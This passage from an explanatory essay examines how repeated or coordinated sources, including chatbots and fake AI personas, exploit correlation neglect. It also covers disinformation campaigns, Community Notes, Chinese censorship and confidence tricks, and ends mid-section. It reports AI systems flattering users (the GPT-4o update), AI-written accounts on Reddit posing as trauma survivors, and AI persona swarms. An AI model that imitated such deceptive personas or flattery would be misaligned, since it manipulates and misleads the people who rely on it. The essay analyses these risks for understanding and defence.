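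This mistake, treating several reports as independent evidence when they come from one source, is called correlation neglect. It can make a weak persuader strong. If each of the three would back the move only when at least 80% sure, a researcher who tested them one at a time would find that the chatbot had persuaded nobody, even though all three back the move after lunch.

A second lunch makes it worse. Each friend arrives at 8 to 1, hears that the others are at 8 to 1 as well, and multiplies again to get 512 to 1, although nobody has learned anything since the chatbot answered. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call the failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". In their model, people's influence on a group depends on how well connected they are as well as on how accurate they are, which is why the manager in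 the middle of Dana's office counted for so much. A chatbot that the whole office consults is better connected than any manager. (Being heard may not be enough, though. In a laboratory test of the theory, Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012), in *Influential listeners*, found that influence also depended on listening to many others.)

Friends also have knowledge of their own, which ought to help. *Social Connectivity, Media Bias, and Correlation Neglect* (Denter, Dumav and Ginzburg, 2019) models readers of one biased newspaper who each have some private information, then share everything on social media without accounting for the overlap. An invented example shows what can go wrong. Six friends have all read the same report, which supports a false claim at 2 to 1. Each also knows one fact that the others don't, and it is as reliable as the report. Four of these private facts count against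 the claim and two support it.

- Counting the report once, the odds on the claim are 2 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × 2 × 2 = ½, so the friends should think it 33% likely.
- Counting the report six times, the odds are 16 to 1, and they think it 94% likely.

Between them the friends knew enough to reject the claim, and they left the table nearly certain of it.

A person's own information can also overlap with the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who treats her own information and an AI's advice as independent when they aren't. If Priya has read the landlord's brochure and the chatbot has drawn on it too, their agreement adds very little evidence.

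### Why people miss the overlap

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann tested whether people make this mistake when they have every chance to avoid it. Participants at the University of Bonn guessed how many items were in an imaginary container and earned money for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, produced equally reliable estimates. In one round, the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0.

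One group saw those four numbers, and their average, 7.75, is the best guess. The other group saw A's number, 12, and then the average of A's number with each of the others, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, since the second group could recover each original number, for example by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 to get 9. But someone who averages the second set gives computer A five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter, and guesses 9.88. The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

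Enke and Zimmermann scored each person's neglect of the overlap between messages from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The median was 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 without them. Most people scored near 0 or near 1, so a typical group would contain some who corrected for the overlap and some who ignored it. Tripling the money at stake made people take longer to answer but didn't reduce the error.

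These participants had read exactly how the computers produced the numbers and passed a quiz on it. Priya may not know that Tom used the chatbot, so she could easily do worse. But once Tom mentions that he used it, she doesn't need algebra to see the problem.

The number of messages seems to matter in itself. With two computers and two messages, the bias disappeared. When the researchers kept the same two computers but spread their estimates over four messages, the bias returned, although the calculation was no harder. When they taught people about both the overlapping and the independent arrangements and told them to watch for which one they were in, the average bias score fell by about half. Enke and Zimmermann suggest that reminding newspaper readers how many articles come from the same press agency might work similarly. At lunch, it might be enough for somebody to ask where each person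 heard the claim.

Too much agreement is another clue that peers may not be independent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers would visibly disagree. With twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will dissent in about 61% of cases. People who have thought separately about a hard question should therefore expect some disagreement. If they find none, they may all be repeating one source, and they can't tell from their agreement alone whether they are right.

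Consulting several chatbots helps only up to a point. Sasahara and colleagues cite measurements in which pairs of leading models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16 to 38% of multiple-choice questions, so the models are not identical. But they may have learned from much of the same material, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

### How far a sender could exploit it

So far the source has only repeated itself. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, ask what a sender could achieve by designing messages to exploit a listener who knows how reliable each adviser is but wrongly assumes that they speak independently. The listener at first thinks two possibilities equally likely, and acts once she is two-thirds sure of one. The sender wants her to act on the wrong one.

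| Advisers the sender controls | How often each one tells the truth | How often the listener acts on the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 67% | 33% |
| Two who always agree | 59% | 41% |
| Three who sometimes disagree | 67% | 50% |
| Ten who sometimes disagree | 60% | 67% |

In the third row, all three advisers tell the truth half the time. The other half, two lie and one tells the truth, and they take turns being the honest one. Each adviser therefore tells the truth two-thirds of the time, and the listener would find nothing wrong if she checked any one adviser's record. When the advisers disagree, she sides with the majority and is wrong every time. With enough advisers, the sender can fool her almost always.

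Repeating one message could never raise the sender's success rate above 50%. To do better, the sender needs advisers who contradict each other, so a fake crowd with a few dissenters can mislead people more often than a unanimous one.

Levy and colleagues call this a worst case. The listener must see no connection at all between her advisers, and the sender must stick to the scheme. A listener who understood the scheme could never be fooled, because she would know that the majority lies whenever the advisers disagree. Ten human accomplices would also struggle to keep such a rota going, though one person running ten AI accounts would find it much easier.

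### A peer who gives in

A fake peer can repeat the persuader's claim, and it can also change its mind in front of the target. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site to chat with an AI that encouraged healthier eating. For three quarters of them, a second AI, openly labelled as a "dialogue agent" called Yuu, joined the conversation as another target. Yuu raised doubts for two turns, then either agreed in the third or resisted to the end. Some participants had first made small talk with Yuu.

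People's acceptance jumped at the moment Yuu gave in. Among those who had made small talk with Yuu, attitudes moved 0.63 points further on a five-point scale when Yuu gave in than when it held out. But a persuader deciding whether to use a false peer needs to compare it with having no peer. People who talked to the persuader alone moved 0.36 points further than those who watched Yuu hold out, so a friendly Yuu that gave in was only about 0.27 points ahead of no peer, and chance could explain that gap. Without the small talk, a Yuu that gave in did slightly worse than no peer, which could also be chance.

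One reason may be that Yuu had to express doubts before it could convert, and those doubts made participants more doubtful too. The clearest effect in the experiment was that a peer who never changed its mind made persuasion less effective. Similarly, in Milgram's experiments, peers who refused to obey influenced volunteers far more than peers who urged them to obey. A persuader might therefore gain more from keeping a genuine sceptic out of the conversation than from planting a convert. However, participants knew that Yuu was an AI, and a peer who passed for human might have more influence.

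A persuader with enough fake peers could try to form a majority. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of AI members in groups that had to agree on how to describe an abstract shape, in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. In each of 40 rounds, members met in random anonymous pairs, wrote their own descriptions, and saw their partner's. The researchers then measured how similar in meaning the final descriptions were.

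| Share of AI members | Agreement in the last round |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

When a group had only a few AI members, they adapted to the humans and helped them agree, although the condition with the fewest AIs contained only three in total. When AIs made up a third or half of the group, the two sides diverged. At three quarters, the group agreed again but adopted the AIs' style, replacing images such as a sitting rabbit with lists of triangles and squares. Words from the AIs already made up 61% of the final shared vocabulary when AIs were a third of the group.

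Much of this influence came from the AIs' similarity. They ran on the same model, so their descriptions were alike even before the players communicated, and a human player kept seeing similar phrases from what looked like separate people. Humans at first resisted wording from partners they thought were AIs, but adopted it as it became the norm. When Chen and colleagues told the AIs to stick more firmly to their own descriptions, the group agreed less.

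This experiment tested shared descriptions, not political beliefs. Nobody loses anything by calling a shape a triangle instead of a rabbit, and the AIs weren't promoting a cause. People would probably hold on to their views about immigration for much longer than 40 rounds.

### Four months on Reddit

The best-known field test of AI false peers took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award its writer a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies from accounts that passed as ordinary users. For each reply, AI models drafted sixteen versions, another model picked the winner through a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it before it was posted.

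*Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's unsigned summary, gives these results.

| Who wrote the reply | Share that won a delta |
| --- | --- |
| AI that saw only the post | 17% |
| AI that also had guesses about the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| AI trained on replies that had won deltas before | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

Personal details made almost no difference, as in the AISI study. The AI that imitated the forum's own successful style did worst of the three, so sounding like a forum member doesn't seem to explain the AIs' success.

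The sixfold lead over humans should be treated with some caution. The researchers assigned posts at random among the three kinds of AI, but not between AI and humans. They chose posts that the models could answer without recent news, and they compared AI replies, each the best of sixteen drafts, with all human replies made directly to a post, including offhand ones. They also commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, discarding those that later disappeared. Still, the AI replies that used personal details did better than 98% of the forum's most successful debaters did on average, which is hard to explain by careless human replies alone.

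The most worrying result for people who hope that comparing notes will expose a manipulator is that nobody caught the accounts. Anyone could read the replies, and the users were people who enjoy picking arguments apart, yet the researchers reported that nobody suggested in four months that an AI had written them. The users' votes gave the accounts more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, so many people besides the posters were reading. The experiment didn't measure whether those readers changed their minds.

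The accounts came to light only because the researchers told the moderators about them, as a planned last step. Ho (2025) reports that the moderators then alerted users over a weekend in late April. Nobody had agreed to take part, and the forum bans undisclosed AI content. Some accounts had posed as rape survivors, people who worked with trauma patients, or Black people who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. The researchers had said they checked every comment for harm, but their check evidently passed comments from the invented rape survivors.

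Reddit's top lawyer said the company was considering legal action, and the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) adds that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning.

Those objections seem right, and they apply especially to the false identities. Readers can check an argument about sexual violence, but they usually feel obliged to believe someone who says "this happened to me", and asking a real survivor for proof would be cruel.

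### Would anyone listen to a swarm?

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026) describes accounts that pretend to agree with one another, which the Zurich accounts didn't do. One operator could run thousands of these AI personas, each with its own memory and history. People often rely more on what their peers appear to think than on evidence, but agreement among many accounts is informative only if they are independent, and these wouldn't be. Older detection systems look for accounts that post the same text or keep the same hours, and the personas could avoid both. Real users would then sincerely repeat what looked like a common opinion.

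Most of this is a forecast, and the swarm paper presents the harms as conditional on how platforms work. Sceptics such as Simon reply that an audience is hard to win. Personas that follow only each other persuade nobody. The swarm paper acknowledges that Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. It attributes this partly to the cost and slowness of human staff, which AI would reduce, but cheaper writing doesn't by itself bring in readers.

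The swarm could instead go where people are already talking. The Zurich accounts didn't need followers, because the posters had asked for replies and were waiting to read them. In a residents' group with twelve active members, adding three personas would make them a fifth of the active membership. The sceptics are therefore probably right about swarms that try to persuade a whole country without an existing audience, but their argument seems weaker for small forums, review pages and group chats, where a few accounts can make an opinion look widely shared.

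Readers who know that some peers are fake can partly protect themselves. Suppose 60% of real customers praise a good product, 20% praise a bad one, and the rest complain. Praise is then three times as likely for a good product as for a bad one. If half of all reviewers are fakes who praise everything, praise appears in 80% of reviews of good products and 60% of reviews of bad ones, so it is only 1.33 times as likely for a good one. Five favourable reviews should then multiply the odds that the product is good by about 4, instead of 243 without the fakes. Complaints remain as informative as before, because no fake writes one. A sensible reader would therefore discount praise but still trust complaints, unless rival companies were planting them.

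With that protection, real customers with something good to report lose most of their influence along with the fakes. The swarm paper notes that some operators might even welcome being exposed for this reason, and that people may start accusing genuine users of being bots. If Priya can no longer tell whether the stranger who contradicts a chatbot is a person, she has lost one of her ways to check the chatbot's claims.

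### Two chatbots that users caught

In two episodes from spring 2025, by contrast, people did catch an AI by showing one another what it had written. In late April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users absurdly. Users posted screenshots, including one in which it said a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later said that its tests before release had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off.

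It makes sense that a trial with separate users would miss this, because a person who reads that their business idea is brilliant may well be pleased and has no obvious reason to object. The compliment loses its value when they learn that everyone else was told the same thing. Flattery is an exception to the rule that a persuader is safer telling everybody the same thing, because "you are exceptional" can't be true of everyone who hears it.

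Grok's claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, which Velez and colleagues describe, came to light even more easily in May, because Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X and people could read its replies to strangers without anyone passing them on. xAI, the company behind Grok, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and promised to publish those instructions in future.

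Both episodes were easy to spot for several reasons. A single screenshot was enough to show the fault, and it reproduced the AI's exact words, which a spoken retelling would not. The fault also appeared suddenly, so regular users could compare the chatbot with how it had behaved the week before. And every answer carried the chatbot's name, so nobody had to work out who was speaking, as they would with a fake peer.

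A company that wanted to slant its chatbot's advice on pensions could avoid all of this by keeping the slant small and introducing it slowly. If Priya, Tom and Sam compared their answers, the answers would match, and they would take that as a reason to believe the advice. To notice the slant, they would have to ask another company's model the same question, check an answer they had saved a year earlier, or ask someone who knows about pensions.

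## How have disinformation campaigns fared among people who talk?

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread on purpose. The best-studied campaign is that of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), an organisation in St Petersburg with close links to the Russian government. Before the 2016 US presidential election, its staff ran social media accounts that posed as Americans, apparently to help Donald Trump and to set Americans against one another. Their targets could discuss what they read with anyone.

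### Fifteen people and most of the tweets

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, followed 1,496 American Twitter users through the 2016 election campaign. A polling firm surveyed them in April and late October, then asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers also collected the posts of every account the users followed, 1.2 billion in all, and picked out those from accounts that Twitter later identified as Russian.

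They estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post in the eight months before the election. But about fifteen people, 1% of the sample of 1,496, accounted for 70% of the exposures. In the last month, users' feeds averaged 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, and the median user got no Russian posts. Strong Republicans got about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did, so the Russians were largely promoting Trump to people who already supported him.

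Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's views. On policy issues, the estimated changes averaged 0.05 standard deviations, and for all but one of 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation they could rule out changes above 0.2. Their central estimate for the vote was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

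The top of that interval, 0.78 points, is close to Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points. But only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, so a shift of that size among users would be about 0.16 points among all adults if the users influenced nobody else.

That proviso is the no-interference assumption again, and the study can't test it. Eady and colleagues did capture retweets, which accounted for 75 to 80% of exposures by election day and came mostly from ordinary people. But suppose one of the fifteen heavy readers repeated a Russian claim to his brother over dinner. The study would count the brother as unexposed, so if the claim persuaded him, the campaign would look weaker.

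The study also has more ordinary limits. The researchers looked only at Twitter, did not assign the posts at random, and knew what was in each feed but not what anyone read. Eady and colleagues add that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which made some of them doubt that the election was legitimate. That effect would spread entirely through talk about the campaign, so it could reach people who never saw a Russian post.

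An earlier study by Bail and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result. They surveyed 1,239 American Twitter users in late 2017 and compared those who had interacted with IRA accounts with those who hadn't. According to *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, they found no substantial effect on six political attitudes and behaviours, perhaps because the people who interacted with the accounts were already polarised. The data came from a single month, a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the accounts. The same summary mentions a working paper that did find changes in the frequency and tone of people's tweets after IRA bots contacted them, though its authors call the link a correlation.

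### How far an operation travels

Most campaigns have not been studied this way. Investigators usually find an operation halfway through and don't know what its operators wanted. In May 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) secretly organised two opposing rallies on the same day in Houston, one against an Islamic cultural centre and one in its defence. Fewer than a dozen people came to the first and about 60 to the second, and nobody was hurt. The IRA may have considered this a success because people came, or a failure because no fight broke out.

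Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, therefore proposed measuring something that outsiders can observe, which is how far a message gets beyond the place where its operators planted it. The scale has six categories:

1. The message stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads to other communities on one platform, or the operators post it on several platforms and it spreads on none.
3. It spreads among several communities on several platforms.
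4. Mainstream media report it.
5. A celebrity, politician or other prominent person repeats it.
6. It brings about a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence.

A high category usually means that people outside the operation passed the message on. Another Russian operation in 2016 reached the highest category. Military intelligence officers stole emails from the Democratic National Committee, invented a hacker persona to release them, pitched them to journalists and accepted help from WikiLeaks. The committee's chair resigned. The emails were real, so readers who compared notes would have confirmed them.

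OpenAI uses the scale to rate operations it catches on ChatGPT. Its first report, in May 2024, described five, none of which scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The ratings in OpenAI's 2026 reports vary much more.

| Report | What the operators did | Category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | Defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | 4 (low end) |
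| February 2026 | Placed articles by a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who seems not to exist, on African news sites | 4 (low end) |
| February 2026 | Wrote posts for a pro-Russian network called Rybar | 3 (top end) |
| June 2026 | Posed as Americans angry about data centres and electricity bills | 2 |
| June 2026 | Attacked US tariffs and technology policy | 1 |
| August 2026 | Promoted a supposed think tank with copied research | 3 (low end) |
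| October 2026 | Ran a front research centre in Latin America | 5 |

The February cases come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the June cases from its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), and the August case from its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The rating for the data-centre campaign comes from CyberScoop, which notes that OpenAI isn't neutral because it wants to build data centres. The October operation comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted.

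Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI persuasion hardly works outside studies, citing the low scores in OpenAI's first report as part of the evidence. Higher scores since then have made that evidence out of date, but they don't refute his claim, because it isn't clear that AI did the persuading. In the Category Five case, the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material.

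A high category doesn't always mean that the public took an interest. OpenAI couldn't establish how the articles about the cult leader got onto regional news sites in Argentina. Another operation, a Chinese one that OpenAI put in Category Four, placed articles in Latin American media and may have paid for at least some of them. An editor who runs a paid article has not been persuaded, and readers may have skipped it.

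The Rybar case shows how little wording can matter to a tweet's reach. One operator asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. The accounts differed in other ways too, but if the model had been the main influence on reach, views of six tweets from one prompt should not have differed more than two-thousandfold. This supports the sceptics' doubts about AI swarms that have no audience.

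Nimmo designed the scale to approximate potential impact, and says that spread doesn't necessarily mean that anybody changed their mind. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) argues that to find out, researchers have to compare what people did with what they would probably have done without the campaign. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, finds the scale appropriate for campaigns that try to go viral but limited for others. For example, an operator who wants to silence one critic only has to reach that critic. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described spreading a false obituary of a dissident, with photographs of a gravestone, and claimed that harassment had led some dissidents to post less or give up.

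### When the audience writes the story

The front research centre in Latin America relied on local staff who did not know whom they worked for. It presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in the region. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the staff appear to have done their research in good faith, and much of what the centre published was their own original work. A colleague who questioned their motives would therefore have found nothing wrong.

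Kate Starbird of the University of Washington and her colleagues study a more open version of this, which they call participatory disinformation. Prominent people raise a suspicion, ordinary people look for evidence of it in their own lives, and the prominent people then repeat what the public has found. Nobody has to write the whole story, and most contributors believe what they say.

One example is the SharpieGate rumour. For months before the 2020 election, Trump had told supporters that it would be rigged. On election day, 3 November, poll workers in Maricopa County, Arizona, gave voters Sharpie felt-tip pens because the ink dries quickly. Some voters noticed that the ink bled through the paper and worried that the counting machines would reject their ballots. The worry was reasonable but mistaken, because the machines could read the ink and the printers had offset the two sides of the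 ballot so that any bleed-through would miss the boxes on the back.

Voters told each other about the pens online, and a video of people discussing them outside a polling place spread widely. Others then remembered they had used a Sharpie too. Some looked up their ballot on the county's website and found the word "cancelled", which referred to a postal ballot they had requested but not used. The rumour now combined a motive (Trump's warnings), a method (the pens) and apparent proof (the website), each from a different source.

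On 4 November, politicians including the Arizona congressman Paul Gosar took up the rumour about the pens. Voters filed a lawsuit, the state's attorney general asked the county for an explanation, and protesters gathered that night outside the building where officials were counting votes. The next day the attorney general said he was satisfied that nobody had lost their vote because of the pens. By Nimmo's definitions, the rumour had reached Category Six in about a day, since it had led to an official inquiry.

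In SharpieGate, comparing notes did not expose the falsehood, because the voters' reports were accurate. Groups did better in the lie-detection experiments because somebody was lying and the members could discuss the signs. The SharpieGate voters had used Sharpies, the ink had bled through, and the website did show "cancelled". Even a careful listener who checked that the reports were independent would have been right to believe them. The mistake was in how everybody interpreted the reports, and that interpretation did come from a common source. An election official who knew how the ballots worked was the person most likely to correct it, but people who expected fraud were suspicious of such officials.

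The case also complicates the idea of a persuader's reach. If Trump's warnings are the message, they had already reached nearly everyone, and months of exposure had produced no protest outside that building. Conversation linked the warnings to something voters had seen for themselves, rather than making the warnings more widely known.

### Comparing notes in public

The social network X organises note-comparing through a system called Community Notes. A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading can write a short correction, and other volunteers rate it. X displays the note under the post only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. This makes it hard for one political side to vote its own notes through. It also provides a rough guard against correlation neglect, since agreement between people who normally disagree is better evidence than agreement among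 friends.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, studied about 40,000 posts on X for which volunteers had proposed notes. They estimated how each post with a visible note would have spread without one, using similar posts whose notes X never displayed. Once a note appeared, the post received about 46% fewer reposts than it otherwise would have. But over the post's whole life, the reduction was less than 12%.

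The difference between the two figures comes from delay. If a note cuts later sharing by about 46% but total sharing by only about 12%, about a quarter of the sharing was still to come when the note appeared (0.12 ÷ 0.46 = 0.26). In *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts reduces the sharing of false news*, Renault, Restrepo Amariles and Troussel (2024) also found that notes cut later reposts by almost half. They put the typical delay at about fifteen hours and concluded that the system may be too slow to do much about the spread of misleading posts.

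Part of the delay comes from the safeguard. X could display notes sooner if it didn't wait for ratings from people who usually disagree, but then a group of friends or fake accounts could approve one another's corrections. Volunteers also agree on relatively few notes, and X never displays the great majority of the notes they write.

Neither study measured belief. Someone who reads a note and decides not to repost may have changed their mind, or may still believe the post and want to avoid an argument. The distinction matters little for spillover, since a post won't persuade anyone new if nobody passes it on. It matters more for the people who reposted in the first fifteen hours and may never look at the post again.

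### What the Chinese censors delete

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) studied which social media posts the Chinese government censors. They built software that downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors could get to them, and later checked which ones had disappeared.

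The censors left up much harsh criticism of the government and its officials. They concentrated on posts about events that had brought people together to act or seemed likely to, and they deleted these posts at about the same rate whether they supported or attacked the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, for example, a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation set off a rush on shops in Zhejiang province. The censors deleted many of the posts about the rumour, although it criticised nobody. In an experiment published in 2014, the same researchers wrote their own posts, submitted them at random to a range of sites, and found the same pattern.

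The censors seem to have feared posts that would create common knowledge, as Dana's speech at the staff meeting did. An example is a post saying that hundreds of neighbours will be in the square on Saturday. King and colleagues inferred the censors' aims from the posts they deleted. The deletions are evidence of what the government believed, but they don't prove that the posts would have brought anyone to the square.

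Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when censorship is lifted for some people but not for those they live with. They followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave a random subset of them free tools for reaching the uncensored internet.

Access alone did very little. Nearly half of the students with access to the tool never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news. Chen and Yang therefore also gave some students a temporary incentive to read it, through newsletters and quizzes with prizes. These students kept reading after the incentives stopped. They learned more about events that the government censors, trusted the government less, and became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy, and these changes lasted.

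Some of the knowledge also reached students without access, who did better on questions about censored news if they lived with somebody who was reading it. But the effect was small. When Chen and Yang included this effect in a simple model of how news spreads on a campus, transmission was too weak to inform most students unless many more of them had access and wanted to use it.

This result is useful because the message was mostly true and the students heard it from people they knew well. If even such a message spreads slowly, a campaign can't count on its readers to pass its message on. Foreign news about censored subjects is a special case, though, since Chinese students may have had good reasons not to bring it up, while a rumour about salt needed no encouragement to spread.

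### Unseen, disbelieved or argued away

A campaign that changes nothing may have failed because nobody saw it, because those who saw it didn't believe it, or because they believed it until somebody talked them out of it. As a rough formula,

believers left = people who saw it × share who believed it × share who still believed it after talking

Three invented campaigns can all end with ten believers.

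| Main reason for failure | Saw it | Believed it at first | Still believed it after talking | Believers left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardly anybody saw it | 100 | 10% | 100% | 10 |
| Hardly anybody believed it | 10,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 10 |
| Others talked them out of it | 10,000 | 10% | 1% | 10 |

Some disinformation campaigns get so little attention that their failure can be explained without assuming people resisted them, and view counts are enough to identify these campaigns. In late 2025 a Chinese operation posted videos attacking Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and a month later none of those OpenAI found had more than four views. The ChatGPT user who reported on such work recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments.

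The same explanation applies to most of the people Eady and colleagues followed, who saw few Russian posts or none. The results for the few who saw many are harder to interpret. Many of them already supported Trump, so the posts could do little to shift their views toward him. Any others might have disbelieved the posts from the start, or believed one in July and rejected it in August after an argument with a sister. Surveys in April and October would show the same result in both cases.

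Chen and Yang can separate the first reason from the second because they varied exposure and attention independently. Students with access who didn't read the news kept their views, while students with an incentive to read it changed theirs, so the obstacle was lack of interest rather than disbelief. Those students also held their new views for more than a year while living with people who mostly hadn't read the same things, which is some evidence against the third reason, at least when the information is accurate.

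Community Notes provide the closest evidence of people dissuading one another, but they show an effect only on what people share. None of the studies of real campaigns measured people's beliefs before and after they talked, with a comparison group that did not talk.

It is hard to judge how reassuring these failures are without knowing whether people rejected the messages or hardly anyone saw them. If people saw them and talked one another out of them, a better-funded operator would face the same resistance. If hardly anyone saw them, an operator can try to buy accounts with followers or place articles in newspapers, and by 2026 some were placing articles.

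## Why do some frauds need secrecy while others spread by word of mouth?

Researchers can rarely tell whether anybody believed a disinformation campaign. Belief is easier to observe in fraud, because a target who believes the story hands over money. Some fraudsters order their targets to tell nobody, while others pay them to recruit their friends.

### An office full of accomplices

In *The Big Con* (1940), the linguist David Maurer described the elaborate swindles of American confidence men. A swindler called the roper befriended the victim, or mark, and introduced him to an accomplice called the inside man. In one version, according to biblio-excerptise's notes on the book, the inside man posed as a disgruntled insider who could delay racing results for a few minutes while his friends bet on the winner. Another version used shares instead of horses.

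The mark then visited the "big store", a fake betting parlour or brokerage the gang had filled with accomplices. Patterson Smith's *The Literature of Fraud and Swindling* reports that a swindler named Weil once rented an empty bank and could staff it with colleagues posing as cashiers and customers. These accomplices served as false peers, as fake online accounts can today.

According to Goffman's *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952), the gang then let the mark win some money, persuaded him to stake more, and staged an "accident" or "mistake" that cost him all of it. To get rid of him, they faked a police raid, or the inside man pretended to shoot the roper dead, and the mark went into hiding because he thought he was implicated. According to Bookforum, some marks left without realising they had been robbed.

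If the mark looked likely to complain, one of the gang stayed behind to console him, which they called "cooling him out." Goffman explains that a complaint could reach future marks and police the gang had not yet bribed. The mark also had a reason to keep quiet, because he had joined in partly to prove that he was shrewd and telling the story meant admitting that he wasn't.

Most of these steps made it harder to get an honest second opinion:

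| Step | Whose opinion it blocked or faked |
| --- | --- |
| Choose a tourist | Friends and family, who were far away |
| Tell him the game is fixed in his favour | Police, lawyers and bankers, since he thought he was cheating too |
| Fill the office with accomplices | Other customers |
| Let him win first | His own, if he wanted to test the scheme with a small sum |
| Stage a raid or a killing | Anyone he might have asked straight after the loss |
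| Cool him out | The next mark's, since no warning reached him |

In the early 1900s, a gang ran a fake stock exchange in Denver. Its ropers, who lured victims, looked for tourists in hotels, depots and museums. Locals were off limits, mainly because they were more likely to have political connections, according to *Ace of Spades*, a page on the gang's methods.

### Does it help to tell someone?

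Scammers who work by phone or online often tell the target to keep quiet. DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exposed to Scams* that the scammers' scripts also coach targets on how to answer a suspicious cashier or bank teller. The researchers surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Of these, 47% had ignored the scammer, 30% had engaged without losing money, and 23% had lost money.

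Among people who engaged, those who chose not to discuss the offer with anyone at the time were more likely to lose money, as were those who had nobody to discuss it with. DeLiema and colleagues don't say by how much. People who lost money also scored higher on loneliness (4.5 against 4.0 on a scale from 3 to 9).

This fits the idea that talking protects people, but there are other explanations. Someone who already has doubts is more likely to ask a friend, and might have backed out anyway. The survey took place after the scams, so losing money may have made people lonelier. Some scams are also both more successful and less likely to come up in conversation.

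That last problem could be large. About 56% of people who engaged with an online purchase scam lost money, compared with about 20% for a bogus tax demand. Suppose that talking makes no difference, but 20% of people who engage with a purchase scam mention it to somebody, compared with 80% for a tax demand. If equal numbers of people engage with each scam, 27% of those who talked will lose money, compared with 49% of those who didn't.

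In the survey, 51% of targets avoided a loss when a bank, shop or other organisation stepped in, which DeLiema and colleagues call promising. But about 57% of everyone who engaged with the fraud avoided a loss. The lower rate probably doesn't mean that cashiers make things worse, because they usually step in when a target is about to pay, and by then many of the doubters have dropped out. A fair comparison would be with other people who were about to pay and whom nobody tried to stop.

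The sample is also unusual, because fewer than 2% of the more than 90,000 people invited took part and only 23 of the scams were investment frauds. Later work in the series focuses on beliefs. The FINRA Foundation's *Exposed To Scams* (2021) uses interviews with 17 people to examine whether challenging consumers' beliefs could protect them, and DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2025), in *Exposed to Scams*, ask which beliefs about the world are associated with falling victim. A bank could test whether talking protects people by asking a random half of customers making unusual transfers to call a friend first.

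### Friends who have already been paid

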